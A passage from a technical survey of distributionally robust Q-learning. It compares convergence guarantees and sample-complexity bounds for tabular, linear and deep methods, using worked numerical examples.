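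The two objectives agree here only because λ = 1.5 was chosen to match. A hard radius lowers the mean by √ρ times the standard deviation of v, whereas the penalised version lowers it by the variance divided by 4λ, as long as the adversary doesn't have to push any probability below zero. The reductions are equal when λ is the standard deviation divided by 4√ρ, which for the risky action is 3/(4 × 0.5) = 1.5. An action with half the standard deviation would need λ = 0.75, so no single λ matches the same radius at every state-action pair.

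The values can also differ when the adversary makes the same choice. At λ = 3, the adversary lowers the good state's probability to 0.75, as it does under the hard radius. But the value now includes a penalty of 3 × 0.25, which raises the expectation from 7.5 to 8.25 and the risky entry to 7.425, so the risky action now beats the safe one.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a given initial distribution, every radius has a λ that gives the same optimal value, and every λ has such a radius. The optimal policies can still differ. Suppose the learner must choose between the risky action and one that leads to value 8.7 with probability 0.9 and 3.7 with probability 0.1. Before discounting, a hard radius of 0.25 gives 7.5 for the risky action and 7.45 for the other. A λ of about 0.80 gives the same optimal value of 7.5, but the other action now attains it, and the risky one is worth 6.2.

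Yang and colleagues make two main assumptions about the single trajectory. First, they assume fast mixing, which means that under the fixed policy that collects the data, the probabilities of being at each state-action pair approach their long-run values exponentially fast. Second, they assume that every pair has a positive long-run share of visits. The last state in their own test problem was originally impossible to leave, so they had to add a route back to the first state. Their proof explicitly handles dependent samples and updates to one pair at a time. It doesn't cover a learner whose policy changes with its Q table, and they leave that case open.

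The second assumption is strong convexity, though strong concavity would be the more exact name because the learner maximizes over η. The slope must pull η towards its best value η* at least in proportion to the distance between them, with a constant factor κ > 0. This rules out a flat top and helps η keep up as η* moves. Whenever the table changes, η* changes too, but by no more than the largest change in the state values. The table's steps shrink like 1/t and those of η only like t^(−2/3), so a strong enough pull closes the gap between η and η* faster than changes in the table widen it. If the pull were too weak, η could lag behind and leave an error in the Q targets. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee convergence on a trajectory without this assumption.

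For the χ² penalty, they show that the assumption holds with κ = 1/(6(λ + 1/(1 − γ))). They examine the curvature only at the best η, but concavity extends the bound to the rest of the permitted range. At λ = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, κ is 1/69. Because κ doesn't depend on the nominal probabilities, users can verify the assumption before collecting any data. The assumption also holds for the safe action, whose dual expression is smooth at its best η of 8.

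Users still need to know the smallest visit frequency, μ_min, because the prescribed step sizes for η and Q are inversely proportional to it. They can estimate it from a trial run with the same policy. Under these assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected largest error in the table goes to zero. The limit is the optimal table of the penalised problem, so a user who wants protection within a specified radius still has to find a suitable λ. The matching theorem doesn't show how to compute λ from samples.

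## How many samples does convergence take?

The limit theorems for robust Q-learning don't provide a convergence rate, a stopping time or an error bar. A learner can meet all their conditions and still converge too slowly to be useful, even in a problem with one state and one action.

Suppose a state's only action earns nothing and always leads back to the same state. The correct Q-value is 0, and the table entry starts at 10. There is no noise, and the adversary has no other state to send the learner to. The target of each update is γQ, so an update with step size α multiplies the entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the error after t updates shrinks like t^(−(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9 this is t^(−0.1), and the entry is still about 2.35 after a million updates. Reducing the error by another factor of 10 takes 10^(1/(1−γ)) times as many updates, which is 10^10 times as many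 at γ = 0.9 and 10^100 times as many at γ = 0.99.

The user can't tell this from the size of the updates. The millionth update changes the entry by roughly 2 × 10^−7, but only because the step size is small. In robust value iteration, a last change of that size would mean a remaining error of at most 2 × 10^−6, whereas here the error is about a million times larger.

Wang and colleagues use rescaled step sizes, 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) for update k. In the one-state problem, update k then multiplies the error by

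(1 + (1 − γ)(k − 1)) / (1 + (1 − γ)k)

Each numerator cancels the previous update's denominator, so after k updates exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) of the starting error remains. A tenfold reduction takes 90 updates at γ = 0.9 and 900 at γ = 0.99. Both schedules satisfy the usual two conditions on step sizes, so the limit theorem gives the same guarantee for both.

Larger steps make the estimates noisier. Suppose the reward is now 1 or 0 with equal probability. The correct entry is then 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9. With rescaled steps and a table that starts at zero, the entry after k updates is the sum of the rewards divided by 1 + (1 − γ)k. Its standard deviation is about 0.5/((1 − γ)√k). Reducing this to 0.1 takes 2,500 updates at γ = 0.9 and 250,000 at γ = 0.99, so the number of samples grows like 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) even in this simple problem.

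In larger problems the value of the next state also varies, by up to 1/(1 − γ), which can add two more powers of 1/(1 − γ). Li and co-authors, whom Wang and colleagues cite, proved that ordinary Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per state-action pair in the hardest problems. The best methods for the ordinary problem need on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). These two rates, which are 10^6 and 10^5 at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, are useful for comparison with the robust bounds.

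### Bounds for learning with a simulator

Each robust bound is a product of powers of the problem's parameters, a constant and logarithmic factors. Summaries leave out the constant and the logarithms. The table below gives the leading term per state-action pair for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, p_min = 0.1 and a radius ρ of 0.1. The total number of samples is this figure times the number of pairs.

| Method | Set | Leading term | Value | Radii covered at p_min = 0.1 |
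|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel (2023) | KL | 1/(ρ⁴ p_min⁶ (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | 10^17 | up to about 0.051 |
| Fixed batches (2024) | KL | 1/(p_min³ (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | 10^10 | below about 0.004 |
| Variance-reduced (2024) | KL | 1/(p_min³ (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 10^9 | below about 0.004 |
| Truncated multilevel (2024) | KL | 1/(p_min² (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | 10^9 | any |
| Truncated multilevel (2024) | total variation, χ² | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | 10^7 | any |
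| Redirected next states (2026) | total variation | 1/((1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, ρ) ε²) | 10^6 | any below 1 |
| Value iteration on an estimated model | total variation | 1/((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, ρ) ε²) | 10^5 | any below 1 |

The first three rows do not apply at a radius of 0.1, because their theorems require smaller sets. Moving to a permitted radius raises the 2023 bound of Wang and colleagues, to 1.6 × 10^18 at ρ = 0.05 and 1.6 × 10^22 at ρ = 0.005. This increase can't reflect the real difficulty of the problem, because a robust problem with a tiny radius is almost the ordinary one, for which 10^6 is the right order. The same four researchers say they expect the number of samples to stop depending on the radius when the set is small, as it does in their 2024 bounds.

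They also suspect that the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) in the 2023 bound should be a fourth power. When they ran their algorithm for a fixed number of updates on a four-state problem known to be hard for ordinary Q-learning, the error grew almost exactly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Since the error falls with the square root of the number of updates, the number of samples needed to reach a given error would grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

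The KL and total variation rows describe different adversaries. At a radius of 0.1, a KL adversary can lower the risky action's chance of reaching the good state from 0.9 to about 0.74, but a total variation adversary can lower it only to 0.8. The last row gives a result by Shi and co-authors, as Jiao and Li report it, for a learner that stores a full model.

Both multilevel bounds keep the expected squared error below ε². With ε = 0.1, the chance of an error above 0.45 is then at most (0.1/0.45)², or about 5%. In the other Q-learning theorems, the user sets the failure probability directly, and the sample bound depends on it only through a logarithm.

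The fixed-batch bound can be taken apart to see what drives the number up. Wang and colleagues limit the final error by three terms, which at these values are, apart from constants and logarithms,

- starting error: 1,000/k
- plug-in bias: 100,000/n
- noise: about 3,160/√(nk)

where k is the number of updates and n the batch size. To get each below 0.1, the learner needs 10^4 updates with batches of 10^6, or 10^10 samples. The noise term alone would be satisfied with 10^9, so the bias is what raises the total. The bound on the bias is very cautious. For the χ² set in the running example, the estimate was too high by about 2/n, and value iteration can magnify such an error at most ninefold. A batch of 180 would be enough to keep that below 0.1.

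In the variance-reduced version, the large batches account for nearly all the samples. The prescribed batch sizes add up to about 2 × 10^9 samples per pair over seven epochs, and three quarters of these are in the last large batch. The learner uses that batch for a single estimate of the robust update, which resembles a sweep of value iteration on an estimated model.

The truncated multilevel method of Wang and colleagues, a different team, is the only Q-learning method in the table with a KL bound at a radius of 0.1. Its 10^9 figure counts updates, and each update uses around 60 next states on average at the prescribed cutoff. This logarithmic factor alone raises the total to about 6 × 10^10 next states.

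These figures are upper limits that hold for every problem with the given features, so a particular problem may need far fewer samples. For the risky action with a KL radius of 0.1, if the learner again knows the values of the next states, it can estimate the chance of the good state from n samples and compute the worst case once. A small error in the estimated chance shifts the worst-case chance by about 1.5 times as much, so the standard deviation of the risky entry is about 4.1/√n. Roughly 6,600 samples are enough for an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% probability. Learning the next states' values as well would take more samples, but is very unlikely to take 10^9 in a problem this small.

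Some theorems also require step sizes too small to be practical. The 2023 theorem with shrinking steps uses 4/((1 − γ)(k + K)), where K is a fixed offset that limits early noise. At ρ = 0.05, K exceeds 10^14 before constant factors, so the first update moves the table less than a trillionth of the way to the target. Wang and colleagues used 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) in their simulations instead.

### Redirecting next states on a trajectory

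Jiao and Li obtain the 10^6 in the table with a method that also works on a single trajectory. They alter the samples instead of using the dual form. In a total variation set, the worst case moves probability ρ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state. The learner can imitate this by treating some of its transitions to valuable states as transitions to the least valuable one.

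For the risky action and a radius of 0.2, the learner should move 0.2 of the good state's 0.9 probability to the bad state. So when it reaches the good state, it uses the bad state's value in the update with probability 2/9 and the good state's value otherwise. The good state's value is then used with probability 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, and the target averages 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, the correct robust entry. The trajectory still continues from the state the learner actually reached.

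With many possible next states, the learner needs a value threshold. The learner redirects every next state above the threshold, keeps every one below it, and redirects those exactly at the threshold just often enough to bring the total redirected probability to ρ. The threshold depends on the nominal probabilities, so the learner has to estimate it from the trajectory.

A single estimated threshold would be fragile. In the example, the correct threshold is 10. If the estimate were 9.99, the learner would redirect every visit to the good state, and the risky entry would fall to 0. At 10.01 it would redirect none, and the entry would rise to 8.1. Jiao and Li therefore estimate a narrow interval around the threshold by bisection. For each state-action pair, the learner does the following:

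1. It starts with the interval from −0.1 to 1/(1 − γ), which must contain the threshold because rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Over the next N visits to the pair, it records how often the value of the next state lies above the midpoint.
3. If this share is at least ρ, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If the share is at most ρ, the midpoint becomes the new upper end.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the interval is narrower than a set tolerance.

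The learner then keeps next states with values up to the lower end and redirects those above the upper end. It redirects a next state between the two with probability

(ρ − share above the upper end) / (share above the lower end − share above the upper end)

The values inside the interval are almost equal, so it hardly matters which of them the learner redirects, as long as the total is right.

In the example, the first midpoint is 4.95. Suppose 88 of 100 visits lead to the good state, a share of 0.88 instead of the true 0.9. The lower end moves up to 4.95, and the redirection probability becomes 0.2/0.88, or about 0.227. The good state then counts with probability 0.695 instead of 0.7, which lowers the worst-case expectation from 7 to 6.95. The estimation error now causes a small error in the target instead of a jump from one extreme to the other. Shrinking the interval to a width of 0.01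 takes ten halvings.

The right redirection also depends on the values of the next states, which change with the table. The algorithm therefore runs in stages and freezes the state values at the end of each. During a stage, the learner updates the table using the values frozen two stages earlier and the redirection rule it estimated for them in the previous stage. It uses the same visits to estimate the rule for the most recently frozen values. As in Sester and Decker's method for finite lists, the learner picks the worst case from old data and evaluates it on new data.

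The learner stores about a dozen numbers per pair, or about 120,000 in the earlier example with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

The schedule looks wasteful. By one of the paper's lemmas, the first stage takes more than a third of all samples. The frozen state values are zero throughout that stage, so the learner spends it learning the immediate rewards, which the paper assumes are already known. The second stage also uses values of zero. This slow start doesn't change the powers in the bound, but a practical version could presumably start much faster.

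### What the trajectory bound depends on

When samples come from a trajectory, the learner has to wait for enough visits to the least visited state-action pair, so the bound contains the smallest visit frequency, μ_min. It also contains the mixing time, t_mix, which measures how long the starting pair affects where the trajectory is likely to be. t_mix is the number of steps after which, for any starting pair, the distribution of the current pair is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution. For example, suppose the states form two equally visited groups, and the trajectory moves around quickly within each group but switches groups with probability 0.001 per step. Then t_mix is about 350.

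Jiao and Li prove that their table is within ε of the optimal robust table, with a probability the user chooses, after a number of steps of the order of

1/(μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, ρ)) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

At the running values, this is 10^6/μ_min + 10 t_mix/μ_min. The second term, which accounts for mixing, is larger only if t_mix exceeds 100,000 steps. If the trajectory visits 100 state-action pairs equally often, μ_min is 0.01 and the first term is 10^8 steps.

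The full condition in the theorem contains six logarithmic factors, which greatly affect the number of steps required. For the same 100 pairs and a failure probability of 5%, it requires about 10^15 steps even if every unspecified constant is 1. The theorem describes some of these constants only as "large enough". The bound shows how the requirement changes with γ, ε or ρ, but it is not suitable for deciding how many steps to run.

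The theorem also requires that the policy collecting the data stay fixed and that the trajectory mix fast, as with the method of Yang and colleagues. The user must supply μ_min and the total number of steps before the run, because both affect the step sizes and the number of visits N that the learner uses for each halving of the interval.

For a given accuracy, the leading term never exceeds the one for ordinary Q-learning, and it falls as the radius grows beyond 1 − γ. It may seem odd that a harder goal should need fewer samples. The reason is that a total variation adversary can send probability ρ to the least valuable state from anywhere, so no state can be very much better than the worst one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and the worst state value is at most

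1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ))

At γ = 0.9 this limit is 10 for a radius of 0, about 5.3 for 0.1 and about 3.6 for 0.2. The targets are less noisy when the values of the next states differ less.

This argument and the theorem both assume the same radius at every state-action pair. In the running example, as with contamination sets, a common radius of 0.2 would give the risky action the higher worst-case value. If the user switched off redirection for the safe action, the limit on the range of values would no longer follow, and neither would the theorem's reduction in samples from a larger radius.

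### Slower and faster rates

The penalised method of Yang and colleagues also has a finite-sample bound on a trajectory. According to Jiao and Li, its error for the χ² penalty falls like t^(−1/3), compared with t^(−1/2) for their own method. A tenfold reduction in error then takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times. Jiao and Li give the number of steps as

1/(μ_min⁹ ε³ (1 − γ)⁹) × (1/(1 − γ)⁶ + t_mix³)

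up to logarithms. With μ_min = 0.01 and fast mixing, this is 10^36 at the running values. The mixing time of 350 from the two-group example would multiply it by more than 40.

The two methods solve different problems, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Jiao and Li attribute the slower rate to the dual variable η, which has to converge faster than the table. Yang and colleagues shrink the step size of η like t^(−2/3). Random fluctuations are proportional to the square root of the step size, so η fluctuates by about t^(−1/3). But the dual expression is flat at the best η, so a small error in η barely changes the average target, and the method may well converge faster than its bound guarantees.

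The three-speed method of Liang and colleagues has only a limit theorem, which gives no convergence rate. Zeng and Doan study coupled updates of this type in general. For the standard method with N coupled equations, their bound on the expected squared error after t steps falls like t^(−2/(N+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1/t for one equation but only t^(−1/2) for three. At that rate, reducing the error itself tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps.

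Zeng and Doan trace the loss to the way noise spreads. In the standard method, each variable moves in a direction computed from the latest sample, and an error in one variable reaches all the others at the next step. The slower variables need small steps to limit this effect. In the accelerated version, the learner keeps a running average of each variable's directions and moves the variable along that average. The averages are less noisy, so the learner can take larger steps. They prove that the expected squared error then falls like 1/t for any number of equations, again ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the samples come from a single trajectory.

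This brings the increase in samples needed for a tenfold reduction in error back to a factor of 100. But the theorem assumes strong monotonicity, which the robust Bellman operator does not always satisfy, so the faster rate applies to robust Q-learning only where that condition holds or a separate proof makes it unnecessary.

### What no algorithm can beat

An upper bound can be large because the problem is hard or because the proof is loose. A lower bound helps show which. The usual proof of a lower bound constructs two problems that produce very similar samples but have different optimal policies. A learner with too few samples cannot distinguish them, so it must do badly on at least one.

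For total variation sets, Jiao and Li cite a lower bound by Shi and co-authors that matches the last row of the table apart from logarithmic factors. Robust value iteration on an estimated model therefore needs about as few samples as any method can. Jiao and Li's Q-learning needs more by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten at γ = 0.9. Plain Q-learning can't avoid the same extra factor in the ordinary problem, and Jiao and Li conjecture that this is also true in the robust problem. Variance reduction does remove the factor in the ordinary problem.

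For KL sets, Wang and colleagues published new upper and lower bounds in 2026. Their upper bound is for value iteration on a model estimated with a simulator. For radii up to 1, the number of samples per pair that is enough for a policy within ε of the best robust value is of the order of

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) × [min(e^(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min) + √ρ/(1 − γ)]

With the running values, the square bracket is 7.3 + 3.2 = 10.5, so the bound is about 10^6 samples. The best earlier bound is 10^7. When the radius is very small, the bracket is close to 1 and the bound is about 10^5, the same as for the ordinary problem.

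This ε limits the policy's loss, whereas the ε in the Q-learning bounds limits the table's error. At γ = 0.9, a policy loss of at most 0.1 is guaranteed only if the table is accurate to 0.005. Tightening the table's error from 0.1 to 0.005 multiplies the leading terms in the Q-learning bounds by 400, which widens the gap to the model-based method.

The matching lower bound, for radii from 1 − γ up to ln(1/p_min), is

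1/((1 − γ)³ε²) × max(1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p_min)

Any learner given fewer samples than this, up to constant and logarithmic factors, fails on at least one of two problems with probability above 1/8. As printed, the theorem covers only small ε, below about 0.003 at γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, so it does not apply at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.003, the lower bound is about 10^8 samples and the upper bound is about 10^9.

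How closely the two bounds agree depends on p_min, the probability of the rarest transition. If p_min is at least 1 − γ, the bounds match in order for radii up to (1 − γ)² and from 1 to ln(1/p_min). Between (1 − γ)² and 1, they differ most at a radius of 1 − γ, by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ), or about 3.2 at γ = 0.9. Beyond ln(1/p_min), the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state, and the number of samples needed drops to the order of 1/p_min, whatever the target accuracy.

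The bounds agree less closely when transitions are rarer. According to the paper's introduction, they differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p_min, whichever is larger, but the paper's detailed comparison allows a larger gap. For γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.001 and a radius just below 0.1, the introduction's limit is 100, but the listed rates differ by a factor of about 316. We can't tell from these bounds whether a problem with such rare transitions is really that hard.

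For radii from 1 up to ln(1/p_min), the lower bound is clearly above the number of samples ordinary learning needs. So with a KL set, robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning, while with a total variation set it is not. The difference comes from rare bad states. If a bad state has a nominal probability of 0.01, a KL adversary with a radius of 0.1 can raise that probability to about 0.08. A small error in the estimated probability changes the worst-case probability by 3.3 times as much. A total variation adversary adds the same amount of probability whatever the estimate is, so it does not magnify the error.

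The lower bounds apply to Q-learning with a simulator because they hold for any method that learns from the same samples. The upper bounds for model-based learners don't carry over, because those learners reuse all their data in every sweep. Suppose a model-based learner has 9,600 sampled next states for each state-action pair and runs the 96 sweeps from the earlier example. With the same number of samples, a Q-learner that discards them after each update could use only 100 new ones in each of 96 updates. Its plug-in estimates would have ten times the noise and, for a smooth set such as χ², roughly 96 times the bias. Averaging over many updates can remove much of the noise, but it doesn't remove the bias.

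Wang and colleagues remark that their analysis can be adapted to model-free algorithms and might improve the bounds there, but they do not carry out the adaptation. For a KL set at the running values, the bound for the model-based method is about 10^6 samples per pair, and the best Q-learning bound that covers the radius is about 10^9. No lower bound here applies to robust Q-learning alone, so better proofs might close much of that gap without changing the algorithms.

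## Does convergence survive outside finite, discounted problems?

The tabular theorems assume a separate entry for every state-action pair and enough visits to each. A camera image or a set of share prices can take far more values than a learner could visit, so large applications replace the table with a function that has fewer parameters. With linear features, the user describes each pair (s, a) by a short list of numbers φ(s, a), and the learner estimates Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of them, storing only the weights. A neural network learns the features as well as the weights. In both cases, changing the estimate for one pair also changes the estimates for others.

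### How a projection can undo the contraction

After a robust sweep, the new values are usually not a weighted sum of the features, so the learner has to replace them with the closest values that are. This step, called a projection, minimizes the sum of squared differences, with each state-action pair weighted by its share of the data. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but the projection can increase it.

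A problem with two states shows how this happens. The action "advance" leads to the second state from either state, and "reset" leads to the first. There are no rewards, so every correct entry is 0. The learner has a single weight w. It estimates advancing at w in the first state and 2w in the second, and resetting at 0 in both. Let γ = 0.9 and start at w = 1. An exact sweep sets both advance entries to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.8. If the data contain both advance pairs equally often, the new weight minimizes

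(w − 1.8)² + (2w − 1.8)²

which gives w = 1.08. The estimates are now 1.08 and 2.16, further from 0 than before, and every round multiplies them by 1.08 again. A total variation adversary with a radius of 0.1 lowers the target to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, but the weight still grows by 2.6% per round.

The growth depends on which policy collected the data. A policy that picks its actions at random visits both advance pairs equally often. The greedy policy would always advance and so would almost always be in the second state, and with its data the weight would shrink to 1.71/2 = 0.855 in the first round. Q-learning can have this problem because its updates use the value of the best next action, even when the data-collecting policy would choose a different one. Robustness adds another mismatch, because even a learner that follows its own greedy policy gets its data from the nominal model, and that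 policy may visit the states with quite different frequencies under the worst-case model.

Earlier work avoided the difficulty by restricting the discount factor or by proving weaker results. Wang and Zou, for example, analyzed a method with function approximation for contamination sets, but proved only that it converges to a stationary point of a nonconvex objective, which may not be the best solution.

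### Linear features on a single trajectory

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a finite-sample bound for total variation sets and any discount factor below 1. The current version of the paper has a different title, treats χ² sets and uses a different algorithm, so its results are not interchangeable with the earlier ones.

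Both versions divide the trajectory into blocks. At the start of each block, the learner freezes its Q estimates and clips them to between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), a range that contains all possible values when rewards lie between −1 and 1. During the block, it fits new weights to robust targets computed from the frozen estimates. Because these targets don't change with the weights, the fit is an ordinary regression with a single solution. From block to block, the proof uses the contraction of the exact robust operator and treats any change made by the projection as an error, so the projected operator doesn't have to be a contraction.

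A separate dual variable for every pair would bring back the table, so both versions also compute the dual variables from linear features.

In the total variation version, the dual variable is the cap α on the values. The analysis does not work with the kinks in the dual expression, so Mandal and colleagues round them off. A constant L sets how sharp the corners remain, and the rounding error is at most 1/(8L). The learner updates the cap and the Q weights after every transition, and computes its Q targets from an average of the more recent caps. A larger L reduces the rounding error but slows the learning of the cap, whose error is of the order of L/√K after K transitions. Choosing L proportional to K^(1/4) makes both errors shrink like K^(−1/4), so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ transitions, up to logarithms. Once per block, the learner must also go through all states and actions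 to find the lowest state value, so the computation for this step still grows with the size of the table.

The χ² version has to deal with the square root in the dual form. It uses the fact that √Z is the minimum over u > 0 of (Z/u + u)/2, which turns the worst-case expectation into

max over η and u of { η − (c/2) (E₀[(η − v)₊²] / u + u) }

with c = √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the radius in the full χ² divergence. For fixed η and u there is no root around the expectation, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate. In the running example, with a radius of 0.25, the best values for the risky action are η = 15 and u = √45, about 6.71. The Q target is then 8.25 after the good state and −6.75 after the bad one, and the average is 6.75, the correct robust entry.

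In each block, the learner now fits η and u on the first N transitions, freezes them, and fits the Q weights on the next K transitions. Sester and Decker's method separates old and new data in the same way.

Dividing by u is a problem for the safe action because its outcome never varies, which makes the best u 0. The χ² version therefore keeps u above a positive floor ℓ, which makes some worst-case values too low but none too high. With ℓ = 1, the safe action's expectation drops from 8 to about 7.89 and its entry from 7.2 to 7.10, while the risky action is unaffected because its u is well above the floor. More data cannot remove this bias. Mandal and colleagues ran the χ² algorithm with a full table for six million transitions on a small grid with a cliff. Floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller final errors than a floor of 1.

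Lowering the floor ℓ increases the first-stage error, which is of the order of 1/(ℓ²√N). To reach an accuracy of ε, the floor must shrink in proportion to ε, so N has to grow like 1/ε⁶. By this bound, reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many transitions, compared with 10,000 times for the total variation version and 100 times for Jiao and Li's tabular method. These are upper bounds for different algorithms, and the χ² method may do better in practice than its bound.

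Both versions assume finitely many states, known bounds on the rewards, and a fixed data-collecting policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair and mixes fast. They also require that no feature be redundant on the data, which means that μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' weighted covariance matrix, must be positive. If every pair has its own feature, as in a table, μ is the smallest visit frequency. With n features, scaled as the theorems require, μ cannot exceed 1/n.

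### What the linear bounds say about the policy

The total variation version bounds the greedy policy's loss of robust value directly. With enough blocks and transitions, the expected loss is at most ε plus

2γ/(1 − γ)² × E_Q + 2√6 γ²/((1 − γ)²μ) × E_dual

where E_Q and E_dual measure how badly the two sets of features fit. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of E_Q is 180. With ten features, the factor in front of E_dual is at least 3,900. No policy can lose more than 20, because all values lie between −10 and 10, so the bound is already empty when E_Q is above 0.11.

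E_Q is also hard to keep small because it is the largest gap between an exact robust update and its clipped projection over every set of estimates the features can produce. Features that represent Q* perfectly may still have a large E_Q if they fit the updates of other estimates badly. With a table, both errors can be zero.

With poor features, the algorithm can converge to a badly wrong answer without contradicting the theory. Suppose advancing in the two-state problem now gives a reward of 0.01, so its correct entry is 0.1 in both states. Clipping stops the weight from growing forever and the estimates stop changing, but the estimate for advancing in the second state settles at 10. The theory allows the final estimates to be off by E_Q/(1 − γ). That is about 90 here, because the features force the reset entries to 0 when their targets can reach 9, which makes E_Q about 9.

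The χ² version bounds the error of the Q estimates, and the inequality from the planning problem, L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ), converts this to a bound on the policy's loss. For γ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.25, the floor can contribute up to about 5ℓ/μ to the error of the estimates. For a table with 100 equally visited pairs that is 500ℓ, so the floor would have to be below 0.0002 to guarantee that it contributes less than 0.1. The bound of order 1/ε⁶ also holds only if the features can support the accuracy ε. In either version, a user with a given set of features can't reach arbitrary accuracy by adding more data.

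### Robust deep Q-networks

Deep Q-networks (DQN) are the standard way to combine Q-learning with neural networks. The learner stores its transitions in a buffer, draws random batches from it, and fits the network to targets computed from an older copy of the network. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) changes the targets so that the network learns worst-case values. The method handles continuous states and finitely many actions.

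They start from the Wasserstein ball, but the minimum over destinations y in its dual form is usually intractable in a continuous state space. Lu and colleagues therefore switch to the Sinkhorn distance, which adds to the moving cost δ times a relative entropy. The entropy term penalizes the adversary for moving probability in a way that differs from drawing the destination at random from a distribution ν, which the user picks. The minimum then becomes a soft minimum, and the dual form is

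max over λ > 0 of { E₀[−λδ ln E_ν[e^(−(f(y) + λ‖s′ − y‖)/(λδ))]] − λρ }

where f(y) is again the reward for arriving in y plus its discounted value, and y follows ν. The learner can estimate the inner expectation by drawing candidate states from ν. As δ goes to zero, the result approaches the Wasserstein worst case, provided ν covers the whole state space.

Choosing the radius takes some care, because even the nominal distribution has a positive Sinkhorn distance from itself. If the good and bad states are a distance of 1 apart, ν weights them equally and δ = 0.1, then every distribution is at least 0.069 from the nominal one, and a ball with a smaller radius is empty. To let the adversary move 0.2 of the probability, the user needs a radius of about 0.222 instead of 0.2.

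Under the convergence theorem, repeatedly applying the exact robust operator converges to the optimal robust Q function from any bounded continuous starting function, provided that rewards are bounded and continuous and the nominal transition distribution changes continuously with the state. Each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, as in the tabular case, because the contraction proof doesn't depend on the number of states. But Lu and colleagues write that this result "should be read separately from the stochastic optimisation routine" that trains the network. They also prove that, on a bounded state space, some network approximates the optimal Q function as closely as desired, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

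Lu and colleagues' training procedure has a bias that more data cannot remove. For each stored transition, it searches for the λ that maximizes the dual expression for that single next state. Choosing λ after seeing the sample makes the target too high on average, as in the Wasserstein example. For the risky action, the average target approaches 6.48 instead of 6.3 as δ goes to zero. Lu and colleagues point out that extra candidates, better optimization or averaging over more transitions would not generally help. Either learning one λ per state-action pair from fresh samples or sharing one λ across several next states for the same pair would help. They keep the single-sample version because it works when the learner sees only the transition that happened.

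Unlike ordinary DQN, the method also requires the learner to compute rewards for candidate states it never reached and to discard transitions for which the sampled problem has no finite maximum. Lu and colleagues train only if a preliminary check finds that more than 99.5% of transitions are usable, but they warn that discarding could add bias if it removes bad outcomes more often than good ones.

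The paper gives an error bound like the one for inexact value iteration. If each update adds an error of at most η, the long-run error is at most η/(1 − γ). η is the sum of the errors from the network's fit, sampling, the search for λ and incomplete training, plus the bias from choosing λ separately for each sample. The theory does not guarantee that the trained network keeps η small, as the paper acknowledges.

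Their applications are a toy problem and two portfolio problems, one using the S&P 500 index and the other a set of US stocks. In the portfolio problems, ν is a Student-t distribution fitted to the training data and cut off at the extremes. For the S&P 500, they estimated the bias from the choice of λ and found it small compared with how much robustness lowers the values, especially for long positions. The bias depends on the spread of outcomes, so it has to be checked again for other problems.

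Liang and colleagues also built a deep version of their three-speed method and tested it on the control tasks CartPole and LunarLander. It uses two speeds instead of three, which may leave the dual variable η biased. The tabular proof relies on all three speeds, so it wouldn't apply to the deep version even if the neural network caused no problems. If η in the running example settled at 12 instead of 15 and the expectation were otherwise exact, the worst-case expectation would be 7.26 instead of 7.5, making the learner slightly too cautious. A biased expectation can have the opposite effect, as it did for the tabular learner without running averages.

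The χ² version of Mandal and colleagues' work also includes a neural-network test, in which the agent must swing up a pendulum with a motor that sometimes turns the wrong way. During training, the motor reversed each nonzero command with probability 0.1. The χ² radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25, the same shift as in the running example. Mandal and colleagues first trained an ordinary deep Q-network for 150,000 steps, then continued training copies of it with and without robust targets. They tuned the settings on five training runs and report results from ten others.

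At a reversal probability of 0.25, the robust policies scored about 129 points more per episode than the ordinary network when η and u were linear in the network's features (95% interval 95 to 164), and about 125 more when η and u had their own networks (86 to 165). Without reversals, or at a probability of 0.05, the differences were small. The linear theorem covers neither variant, because the features kept changing, the data came from a buffer, and the policy collecting the data changed during training. The experiment compared the robust policies only with the ordinary network, and Mandal and colleagues call it an implementation study rather than a benchmark against other robust methods.

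### Average reward without discounting

Someone who manages a queue or a warehouse may care about the average reward per step over the long run, and discounting would favor early rewards for no good reason. The robust version of this goal is the policy with the highest long-run average under the worst model in the set. Its equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + min over p of Σ_s′ p(s′) max_b Q(s′, b)

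where g is the best worst-case average reward. The entries now measure how much better or worse a starting pair is than the long-run average.

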